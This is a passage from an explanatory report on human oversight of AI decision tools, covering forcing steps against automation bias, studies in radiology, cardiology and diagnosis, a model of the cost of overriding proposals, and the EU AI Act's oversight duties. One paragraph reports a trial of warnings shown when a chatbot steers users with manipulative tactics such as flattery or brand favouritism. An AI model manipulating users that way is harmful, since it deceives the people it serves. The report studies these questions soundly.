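In the strictest version, the person decides before seeing the proposal. The radiologist reads the scan and enters "tumour" or "no tumour". The software then shows the tool's answer, and she keeps or changes hers. This is meant to prevent anchoring, because she cannot start from an answer she has not seen. It should also stop her from looking only for evidence that fits the proposal, or from neglecting areas the tool left unmarked. But she may still doubt herself and give up a right answer once she sees a wrong proposal, as happened in the radiography study described earlier, in which participants answered before seeing the AI's feedback.

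The software can also make her wait. When she opens the scan, it shows a message such as "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the proposal appears. The delay is meant to keep her from saving effort by accepting the proposal immediately. Designers hope she will use the time to form a hypothesis and then check the proposal against it, but she may not think about the scan at all while she waits.

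A third option is to show the proposal only on request. For example, a radiologist reading a scan clicks a button if she wants the tool's answer. She may decide easy cases alone, so wrong proposals on those cases can't mislead her. The button is also meant to reduce underreliance, because people sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their own idea. However, if she clicks it on every scan, she works much as she would if the proposals were always shown.

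Finally, the software can show the proposal and block acceptance until the user states why it might be wrong. For the spot on the lung, she might write that an old infection could have left a scar. This makes her look for evidence against the proposal, and accepting it without thought no longer saves time. But she has already seen the proposal, so this step cannot prevent anchoring, and a busy user may type "poor image quality" every time.

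Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing steps as changing how much effort thinking takes compared with accepting the proposal. On that view, a two-minute check seems like a lot of work when accepting takes a single click, but less so when accepting also takes effort. Designers can add similar effort by leaving part of an explanation for the user to complete. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), the source of the comparison of partial and complete solutions mentioned earlier, tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar.

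### The 2021 experiment on replacing ingredients

Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 199 online participants. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement of similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and proposed replacing an ingredient already low in them.

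The researchers compared six conditions. In one, participants had no AI. In two others, they saw the proposal and an explanation at once, and one of these added a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain. The remaining three used a forcing step, in which participants had to click a button to see the proposal, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Each participant answered 24 scored questions, half under one condition and half under another.

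| | No AI | Proposal shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose both ingredients correctly, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing steps reduced the share of wrong proposals that people followed from 64% to 48%. Even so, participants found the right ingredient far less often than people who answered the same questions without AI. Wrong proposals had lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, from 49% to 8%, and the forcing steps recovered 19 of those points.

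Forcing steps made no clear difference to accuracy over all questions. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, participants with a forcing step found the main source in roughly 67% of questions, compared with 72% for participants without one. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that forcing steps reduce reliance on correct predictions. With one wrong proposal in four, the gain on wrong proposals and the loss on correct ones roughly cancelled out. If the same rates applied to a tool that was wrong one time in ten, a forcing step would lower overall accuracy by two or three percentage points.

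The experiment also gives no reason to prefer deciding first over the other two forcing steps, because the three did not differ significantly on any measure. The 48% figure is for all three combined.

Participants in the experiment disliked forcing steps only mildly on average, though later papers often cite it for that dislike. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they rated designs with a forcing step 3.62 out of 5 and designs without one 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust ratings were 3.72 and 3.91, also not clearly different. Participants did rate the systems with forcing steps as more complex. The stronger evidence is that participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that lets staff choose the design they find most pleasant may therefore end up with one that misleads them.

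Professionals may tolerate more interruption than online participants. Riva, a commentator in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects this in fields such as medicine and law, but says people typically abandon consumer applications that demand mental effort.

The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, participants high in this trait chose both ingredients correctly 11% of the time with a forcing step and 2% without one. For participants low in the trait, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that may be due to chance. Both groups did much better with a forcing step at the simpler task of finding the main carbohydrate source. Forcing steps may therefore make most people look again but lead only some of them to work out the full answer.

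### Heart sounds and a tool that gets worse

The AI in the meal experiment was equally reliable throughout. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 13 November 2026) examines what happens when a tool deteriorates. The 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal.

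The researchers randomly assigned 24 participants to see the AI's classification before hearing each recording. The other 24 listened first, gave a classification and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's answer, could replay the recording, and gave a final classification. Everyone learned beforehand that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation tests.

The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the researchers edited the AI's answers so that its reliability fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

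Across both groups, accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone. In the three later blocks they beat the AI, so they must have rejected some of its errors, but they did worse than people working without it, judging by the initial answers of the group that decided before seeing the AI's proposal. The accuracy of those initial answers did not decline significantly across the blocks.

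In the last block, participants who had decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. Every AI answer in that block was wrong and only two answers were possible, so participants who decided first agreed with the AI's wrong answer 48% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

The two groups did about equally well overall, although the gap between them changed significantly over the four blocks (*p* = 0.037). For the last block alone, the published averages and spreads imply a difference of 12.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 27. These results do not establish that deciding first makes people worse. They also don't support Schlicker and colleagues' prediction that deciding first would help people detect and override errors.

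Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three in each group, mentioned unprompted that the tool had deteriorated. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that decided first, confidence in the first answers had clearly fallen by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI had not clearly fallen until the fourth. Participants were told the AI was 96% accurate, which may have led them to take each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they developed it after seeing the data.

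Deferring to the AI could have seemed sensible. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. By her figures, the probability that the AI is right and she is wrong is 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192, and the probability of the reverse is 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032. When they disagree, the AI therefore seems six times as likely to be right. An independent first answer cannot protect her while she relies on an outdated accuracy figure. She would have to notice that she and the AI were disagreeing far more often than they would if it were still 96% accurate.

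Most of the 48 participants were not fully trained physicians. Eighteen were final-year medical students and 19 were resident physicians, who are licensed but still work under supervision. Adjusting for experience did not change the conclusions, but a difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the later results.

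The failure was artificial. Few tools would go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a real fault might come and go or affect only some patients. Because the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, the study cannot separate their effect from that of the wrong answers. Participants also could not examine a patient or order further tests. In a clinic they would have more ways to resolve a disagreement, but also less time and more distractions.

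### Mixed results in psychiatry and writing

Three forcing steps also failed to reduce the bias introduced by AI recommendations in a 2026 psychiatry experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite. The 373 participants made decisions about violence risk, and the steps failed particularly among those low in need for cognition. Deciding first may make it hard to counter a bias that the person shares, because her own answer would lean the same way as the proposal and she would have no disagreement to investigate.

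Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a forcing step in a trial with 150 participants, using a browser tool that warns people when a chatbot uses manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Participants who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them towards. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other result. The trial therefore provides no evidence that requiring a response worked better than a warning alone.

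Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing questions for AI-written plans, the lists of steps a language model proposes before carrying out a task. The 214 participants reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them, such as a summary of product reviews. Three plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants saw each plan and its draft, judged whether they were ready to use, answered the forcing questions, then judged the plan and draft again and wrote feedback.

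One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The question about assumptions comes close to asking why a proposal might be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues write that Buçinca and colleagues had shown that such a question works, but none of the three forcing steps reported in the 2021 experiment included one.

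Participants asked to look for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than those asked what would happen if a step changed. Neither group differed significantly from participants who were given a "Proceed" button instead of a question. The result supports asking about assumptions over asking about a changed step, but it is much weaker evidence that either question is better than none.

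An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks contradicts the main comparison. In it, looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback relative to the control group (odds ratio 0.45). It also reverses the order of all four groups and the finding that people did worse on the faulty plans. The analysis may have swapped accurate and inaccurate answers, in which case it would favour the question about assumptions, but the published results are not enough to confirm this.

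Participants rated the question about a changed step as more helpful, although those who answered it accepted more faulty plans than any other group. Reported mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups. As in the meal experiment, users' opinions poorly predicted which design protected them.

### Clinician first or AI first in diagnosis

Requiring people to decide first can protect them from a poor tool, but it may get in the way when the tool is good. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) compared two orders of work among 70 US physicians. The physicians had up to an hour to diagnose as many as six written cases and recommend next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate.

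In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the AI the case and read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. The AI also produced a table of agreements and disagreements with comments on each diagnosis. The AI-second group saw the table immediately, while the AI-first group could open it if they wished.

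The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%. The adjusted difference was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial did not show that either order was better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). Before seeing the AI's answers, the AI-second group averaged 75%, which Everett and colleagues used as the baseline for work without AI.

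The trial did not deliberately include wrong proposals, so its results don't contradict the idea that answering first can protect against them. The AI alone scored 87%, compared with the physicians' 75%, so being easily persuaded by it was mostly an advantage. The AI still misled some physicians. In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12.

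The trial also found that the physician's input sometimes anchored the AI's answer, even though the AI was instructed to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases but only 3% of AI-first cases. The AI could therefore have appeared to confirm a physician's wrong diagnosis. To prevent this, the software should generate the proposal without access to the physician's answer and compare the two only afterwards.

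### When a first answer is worth the time

The earlier radiologist example shows the benefits and limits of deciding first. Out of 1,000 scans, the radiologist would classify 800 correctly on her own, and the tool would classify 900 correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 720 scans, both are wrong on 20, and they disagree on 260. The tool is right in 180 of these disagreements and the radiologist in 80.

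Comparing her first answers with the tool's shows which 260 scans deserve another look. To beat the tool, she must settle more than 180 of these disagreements correctly. With an older scan or a colleague's reading to help her, she might settle 80% of them correctly, which would bring her total to 928 correct answers. In the heart-sound study, participants could only replay the same recording, so they had little way to find out who was wrong when there was a disagreement.

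Having the person answer first is therefore most useful when they are reasonably accurate alone and can obtain new evidence after disagreeing with the tool. It is less useful when the tool is much better than the person, and it cannot expose an error that both make. People may also stick to their first answer, as participants in the dermatology experiment described earlier usually did even when the AI was right.

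The extra time depends on how people would otherwise work. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. An extra 92 seconds per case would add about half an hour a day for a doctor with 20 such cases. A compulsory wait of 30 seconds per scan would add over eight hours to a set of 1,000 scans.

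A radiologist who already reads every scan in full loses only the seconds it takes to enter an answer. If the hospital bought the tool so that she could read less, deciding first removes most of the time saved. Interruptions can cause other problems too. *Who Goes First?* (2022) examined a workflow in which 19 veterinary radiologists made a provisional decision before seeing the AI's output. It suggests that AI may help most when it disrupts people's thinking least. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles of language models in decisions, notes that some research has found forcing steps can worsen automation bias. It also mentions the fatigue that doctors develop from frequent alerts.

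A hospital could limit the extra time this takes by requiring a first answer on only some scans. If it chose the scans with the least certain proposals, it would spend the time where errors are most common, but staff would soon learn that a request for a first answer means the proposal is uncertain. Choosing a random tenth of all scans would avoid that problem and give a fair sample of how people read scans without help.

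A sample of first answers is useful even if no decision improves, because the final decisions alone can't show whether the radiologist agreed with the tool or gave in to it. In the running example, her final answer matches the tool's on 915 scans. First answers would show that she had already reached that answer on 740 of them and switched to it on the other 175, correctly on 135 and wrongly on 40. In the heart-sound study, first answers showed that the participants' own skill had not declined while their assisted accuracy fell. Researchers can use first answers as a baseline, and an organisation that pools them may detect a failing tool that no individual user has noticed.

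Independent assessments also help an organisation document human involvement, since the ICO expects a record of how the reviewer took part. Schlicker and colleagues add that making such assessments regularly may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though their study did not test this.

The record is reliable only if the software saves the first answer before it displays the proposal and keeps that answer unchanged if the person later revises their decision. Staff also need a reason to take the first answer seriously. If they know they can correct it seconds later without consequence, some will enter "no tumour" on every scan and wait for the tool's proposal.

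## Authority, time and training for the person who decides

A radiologist who records her own reading before seeing the tool's answer may disagree with that answer and still sign off on it, because overriding it can take extra minutes, require a written justification, or expose her to blame if she is wrong. The pilot study of mostly nurses showed that people sometimes accept proposals they do not fully trust.

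### The personal cost of overriding

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision maker who treats the proposal as a default and bears a personal cost for departing from it. In a simplified version, *q* is the chance, as the person sees it, that the proposal is wrong, *L* is the loss from an error and *c* is the personal cost of overriding. Only two answers are possible and both kinds of error are equally bad. Following the proposal then has an expected loss of *qL*, and overriding it has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*. The person overrides only when

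*q* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*L*)

If overriding is no burden to the radiologist (*c* = 0), she overrides whenever she thinks the proposal is more likely wrong than right. If *c* is 0.4*L*, she has to be more than 70% sure that it is wrong. Suppose she correctly puts the chance at 60% on each of 50 scans. She follows all 50 proposals and makes 20 right decisions, although overriding them all would give 30. If *c* is as large as *L*, she follows even a proposal she knows is wrong.

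In this version, every override carries a penalty, which fits a compulsory form or a call to a senior colleague. In the paper's main model, only a wrong override does, which fits blame. With a penalty of *d* for a wrong override, the threshold is (*L* + *d*)/(2*L* + *d*). A penalty of 0.4*L* raises it only to 0.58, and reaching 0.7 would take a penalty of 1.33*L*. The threshold stays below 1, so fear of blame alone never makes her follow a proposal that she is certain is wrong. But doctors are often uncertain, and McLaughlin and Spiess expect the distortion to be larger in harder cases. They also prove that, in some settings, giving a recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

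The penalty is often unequal. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to be sued for malpractice, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease has to explain why. Suppose a hospital considers a missed tumour ten times as bad as a false alarm. A radiologist who does not fear blame should then clear a patient when the chance of a tumour is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If missing a tumour that the tool flagged feels twice as bad to her, her limit falls to 1 in 21, or about 5%. She then recalls flagged patients with a risk between 5% and 9%, who should go home under the hospital's priorities.

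The same pattern can arise without audits or lawsuits. According to prospect theory, a standard account of choice in behavioural economics, people give losses more weight than equal gains, both measured from a reference point. If the radiologist's reference point is the result of following the tool, and losses count twice as much as gains for her, she overrides only when *q* exceeds two thirds. A hospital might therefore see too few overrides even if it promised never to blame anyone for one.

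The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own. It cites a 2023 study by Albright, which isolated the effect of algorithmic recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how judges weigh risks. This fits the paper's model, but judges might change their behaviour for reasons other than blame. To measure the effect of liability, researchers could give physicians the same cases and proposals and vary only the consequences of an error. One group would face no review, another would have to explain every error, and a third would have to explain only errors made against the tool's advice. If the third group overrode the tool least often, that would be good evidence that blame for deviating discourages overrides.

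### Changing the proposals or lowering the cost

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if people follow one recommendation too readily, the tool should give it less often. If radiologists rarely dare to clear a patient whom the tool has flagged, the tool should flag fewer borderline scans. The best recommendation can therefore differ from the decision the tool should make if it acted alone.

The tool can also answer "don't know" in doubtful cases, which signals intermediate risk and leaves the person no recommendation to override. In one of the paper's examples, the tool's information about a case is a number from 0 (least danger) to 1 (most danger). If the person loses nothing by overriding, the best design recommends the risky action in the lowest third of the range, makes no recommendation in the middle third and recommends the safe action in the highest third. If people follow the safe recommendation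 too readily, both boundaries should move up so that the tool recommends the safe action less often. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some design with a neutral answer does at least as well as the person alone and the tool alone, provided that the neutral answer has no personal downside for the person.

Some tools show a risk score without a recommendation, but a doctor may read a high score as advice to order a test. The paper proposes that these tools hide scores in the middle of the range. A score just above the point where testing becomes worthwhile tells the doctor little, yet she may feel she has to justify ignoring it. Hiding scores withholds information, so if overriding them were no burden to the doctor, hiding them would only do harm.

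These remedies assume that people interpret a missing recommendation correctly, which the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues did not always do.

An organisation can also reduce *c* directly. Many systems could let people override a proposal with one click, just as they can accept one. If the software requires a written reason only for overrides, overriding takes longer than accepting. If it requires the same short reason for both, the effort of writing it appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, which brings the threshold back to 1/2, though every case then takes longer. A less time-consuming option is to audit a random sample of all decisions, so that overriding is no more likely to attract scrutiny than accepting.

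Easy overrides help only people whose doubts are accurate. The radiologist in the running example caught 40 wrong proposals but rejected 45 right ones, so making overrides slightly harder might have prevented some of her mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a reluctance to override may also improve decisions, by the standard of the tool's designer, if the designer and the decision maker disagree about how bad each type of error is.

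### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products or in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

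The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
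- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

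None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product legislation. The scan tool, as a medical device, would probably fall in the later group. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design does not change. After 2028, a hospital could therefore buy a new copy of a tool that its provider never designed to meet Article 14.

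The Act doesn't define how much training or support is "necessary". It sets no minimum time per case and no limit on caseload or on the share of wrong proposals that people follow. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so staffing is largely up to them.

Article 14 is just as brief about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, who believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, point out that it defines the bias in a few words and requires only awareness of it. The provider must enable that awareness, although the user's motivation and the way the deployer organises the work also contribute to the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias and that lawmakers should consider regulating the bias itself as a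 risk.

The cost-of-overriding model shows why awareness of automation bias may change little. A warning might raise the radiologist's estimate of the probability that a proposal is wrong from 55% to 65%. If she overrides only above 70%, she still follows the proposal. The provider would have given her the awareness the Act requires and an override button without changing her decision.

Regulators will also find a breach hard to prove. To show that automation bias distorted a decision, they would need to know the right decision, which Laux and Ruschemeier note is often difficult or impossible to establish. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. A regulator can check that a manual mentions automation bias and that an override button works, but neither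 check shows how people use the tool.

### Reviewers who lack the time to review

The finding mentioned earlier, that many employers are likely relying on solely automated decisions, comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026). The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that it did not conduct an audit or investigation. Some law firms state the result more strongly. DLA Piper (2026), for example, writes that the evidence "showed" that employers made solely automated decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's summary gives no figure for how often reviewers changed an outcome.

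According to Browne Jacobson, another law firm, it was a common mistake to assume that the whole process counts as decision support if a manager reviews a shortlist at some point. The ICO also found that employers who involve people meaningfully must do so consistently for all candidates at the same stage of hiring. In the earlier example of a tool that ranks 500 applicants, the manager read only the top 20. She may have full authority to select someone ranked 300th, but reading the other 480 applications for five minutes each would take 40 hours. Unless her employer gives her that time, her authority over those applicants has no practical effect.

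Caseload limits overrides in the same way when every case reaches a person. Suppose, with invented figures, that a radiologist works seven hours a day and needs five minutes to read a scan fully, or one minute to accept a proposal after a glance. With 84 scans a day, she can read them all. With 200, she can read only 55 fully and must accept the tool's answer on the other 145. With 420, she can only accept. A manager who raises her target from 84 to 200 scans has moved most of the decisions to the tool, even if her job description stays the same.

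Time pressure may also make people rely more on the tool, as it did in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. But their time limit applied to single images, so the experiment cannot show what happens near the end of a long shift. It is more certain that people cannot read more scans than their hours allow, however well they resist pressure.

A hospital that cannot reduce the caseload can still choose which scans its staff read fully. In the earlier example of a tool with four confidence levels, the 100 least certain scans out of 1,000 contained 48 of the 100 errors. Reading those 100 scans fully would take just over eight hours. The hospital would then have to accept that no one had seriously checked the other 900, and treat those decisions as automated.

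### Training on the tool's own errors

People can use extra time and authority well only if they know when to doubt the tool. The usual starting point is general AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what AI systems do and how they fail. The EU's duty on AI literacy, unlike its duties on high-risk systems, has applied since February 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty, so providers and deployers must now take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

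General training has limits, since planted errors misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models. Such a course can teach radiologists that an AI tool makes mistakes, but they also need to know which kinds of scans it tends to get wrong.

The running example shows the difference. The tool is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, and the radiologist is right on 80% of them alone, whether or not the tool is right. When the two disagree, the chance that the tool is wrong is

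(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

She should therefore follow the tool in a typical disagreement, even if overriding it is no burden. Suppose 40 of the tool's 100 errors occur on the 100 scans of patients with scars from past surgery. On these scans, the tool is wrong 40% of the time, and the chance that it is wrong when she disagrees rises to about 73%. On the other 900 scans, that chance falls to 22%.

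| What the radiologist believes | Assumed error rate before she reads the scan | Chance that the tool is wrong if she disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate for all scans | 10% | 31% |
| A general warning has doubled her estimate | 20% | 50% |
| Scan with a surgical scar, error pattern known | 40% | 73% |
| Scan without a scar, error pattern known | 6.7% | 22% |

The general warning gives her no reason to prefer either answer when she and the tool disagree. Training on the tool's error pattern teaches her to trust her own reading on scans with scars and the tool's on the others. She would disagree with the tool on 44 of the 100 scans with scars and be right on 32 of those 44. If she overrode the tool on those 44 scans and followed it on the rest, she would make 920 right decisions, compared with 900 for the tool alone.

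The cost of overriding can cancel this gain. At *c* = 0.4*L*, the threshold is 70%, so a 73% chance of error is just enough for her to override the tool. At *c* = 0.5*L*, the threshold is 75%, so she follows the tool on every scan despite her training.

The hospital could build such a course from past cases in which later tests established the diagnosis. Trainees would read each scan, see the tool's proposal, decide, and learn at once whether they and the tool were right. The cases should include many correct proposals as well as errors, because a course of only errors would teach trainees to reject good advice. Trainees also need to know how common each error is in normal work, because the mix of cases in the course will usually be different.

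The main support for this method is the calculation above. The trial of AI-literate physicians did not include a group that practised on ChatGPT's errors, so it cannot show how much such practice would have helped. The method also needs enough confirmed errors to reveal a pattern. With only five past errors on scans with scars, the AI's apparent weakness on those scans might be due to chance.

Training goes out of date when the tool changes, and the heart-sound study suggests that users may not notice the change. The radiologist who learned about the tool's mistake with scars might keep overriding it after a software update has fixed the problem. Each new version needs a new check of the error pattern, and staff need to be told the result.

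### When a second reviewer helps

A second person can catch an error that the first one accepted. In the running example, the radiologist follows 60 of 100 wrong proposals. If a second radiologist follows wrong proposals at the same rate, and her mistakes are independent of the first radiologist's, both follow the same wrong proposal in only 36 of the 100 cases.

They will rarely be that independent, because some errors are more persuasive than others. Suppose each reviewer follows 90% of the more plausible half of the wrong proposals and 30% of the other half. The average is still 60%, but both reviewers now follow about 45 of the 100. If the second radiologist also sees that her colleague agreed with the tool, she may take this as confirmation and follow nearly all of the 60 that her colleague followed. Each may also check less carefully because she expects the other to catch mistakes.

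The result also depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. The figures below are calculated for independent reviewers who each follow 95% of right proposals and 60% of wrong ones, as in the running example.

| Arrangement | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Tool alone | 900 |
| One reviewer | 895 |
| Two reviewers, either of whom can override | 876 |
| Two reviewers, who must both agree to override | 914 |
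| Two reviewers, with further tests when they disagree | 935 |

If either reviewer can override the tool, the two catch more wrong proposals but also reject about 88 right ones, so the total is lower than with a single reviewer. Requiring both to agree before overriding removes most of these false alarms but catches only 16 of the tool's errors. In the last row, the reviewers disagree on about 134 scans, and the hospital is assumed to settle 80% of those correctly by getting an older scan or another test.

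The EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Any one of them can therefore block a match, which loses some correct identifications but makes sense if stopping the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so people whom police or border officials wrongly identify may not have this protection.

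"Separately" should at least mean that neither reviewer sees the other's answer before answering. But both still start from the same proposed match and may look for features that fit it. An organisation can make one reviewer more independent by withholding the proposal until she has recorded her own view. For example, she could pick the person in the camera image from several similar photographs without knowing which one the system chose.

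A second review also takes staff time. If a hospital assigns two radiologists to every scan without hiring more, each has half as long to read it. Two hurried readings that both follow the tool may be worse than one thorough reading. The hospital could reserve the second reading for proposals that would do serious harm if wrong, or for types of scan on which its records show frequent errors.

### Who bears the blame

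Suppose an AI tool misses a tumour, the radiologist accepts its answer and the patient sues. The radiologist formally made the decision, but she had three minutes for the scan, could not inspect the model, and had no say in its purchase or settings. The objection to this arrangement is that she takes the blame for a system she cannot control, and cannot protect the patient from its errors. The developer can avoid blame by pointing to its instruction to check every output, and the hospital can do so by pointing to her signature.

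Blaming only the radiologist can also prolong the problem, because it gives the hospital less reason to reduce her caseload and the developer less reason to correct the tool. Dismissing her would change neither the caseload nor the tool, and her successor would have the same three minutes to decide.

Several parties can share responsibility, according to what each could have changed. The developer can be held responsible for an error pattern it knew about but did not disclose. The hospital can be held responsible for the caseload, the training, and any decision to keep using the tool after staff reported faults. The radiologist remains responsible for what she could reasonably have noticed and acted on. The EU AI Act similarly gives design duties to providers and staffing duties to deployers, but these duties alone do not determine who must compensate a patient.

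Sharing responsibility works badly if the division does not match the causes of the error. Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism of Article 14 applies here, since a provider might meet its duty with a clear warning about automation bias while a hospital's caseload makes the warning useless. Each party could then show that it had done its part. To decide who was responsible, an investigator would need records of how much time the radiologist had, what she knew about the tool's errors, and whether anyone had reported the same fault before.

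People who share responsibility can still care about mistakes. In the cost-of-overriding model, accountability can lower or raise the threshold for overriding, depending on which errors people answer for. If they answer for every wrong decision, whether or not they followed the tool, their personal loss from an error, *L*, rises. Doubling *L* while the cost of overriding stays the same lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6. If they answer mainly for errors made against the tool's advice, the cost of overriding rises, and so does the threshold.

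In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants followed fewer wrong proposals when a correct solution earned them more money, which offers some support for the first effect. But a 50-cent bonus is very different from the threat of a lawsuit, which might instead make a doctor order unnecessary tests. A hospital can still apply the distinction in its own reviews by asking the same questions whether a doctor missed a tumour by agreeing with the tool or by overriding it.

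## Measuring reliance in controlled studies

Researchers test a forcing step or a training course by comparing people's decisions with and without it. In a controlled study they know the right answer to every case, so they can count how often people follow right and wrong proposals. Their conclusions still depend on what they count and what they compare the final decisions with.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

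Reliance is a behaviour, but the easiest way to study it is to ask people about an attitude, how much they trust a tool. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that trust and reliance may not match. Someone may trust a tool highly because it tends to agree with them, and someone else may distrust a tool but have to use it anyway.

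In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the AI followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Their ratings therefore accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often they followed the recommendations, and only about 7% of the variation in whether they used the AI's explanations.

Even a perfect correlation would not solve the problem, because a rating covers the tool as a whole. Like the agreement rate, it can't show whether the proposals a person rejects are the incorrect ones.

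### Own answer, proposal, final answer

Most researchers therefore record behaviour in two steps. The participant first answers the case alone, then sees the tool's proposal and keeps or changes the answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. With the first answer, researchers can distinguish people who already agreed with the tool from those who changed their answer to match its proposal.

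The two-step design may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure, because making participants decide before they see the proposal is itself a cognitive forcing step. People may look harder at the case because they have to commit to an answer, or they may defend an answer they would otherwise have dropped. If a hospital normally shows the proposal at once, a two-step study could underestimate how often its staff follow wrong proposals.

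Researchers can instead have people read the same cases weeks apart, once alone and once with the tool, as in the pathology and breast-screening experiments described earlier. But some readers may remember the images, and people don't always give the same answer twice even without a tool. Researchers can also use a separate control group that works without AI. They might find that radiologists are right on 80% of scans alone and follow 60 of 100 wrong proposals with the tool, but they couldn't tell how many of those 60 errors the radiologists would have made without it.

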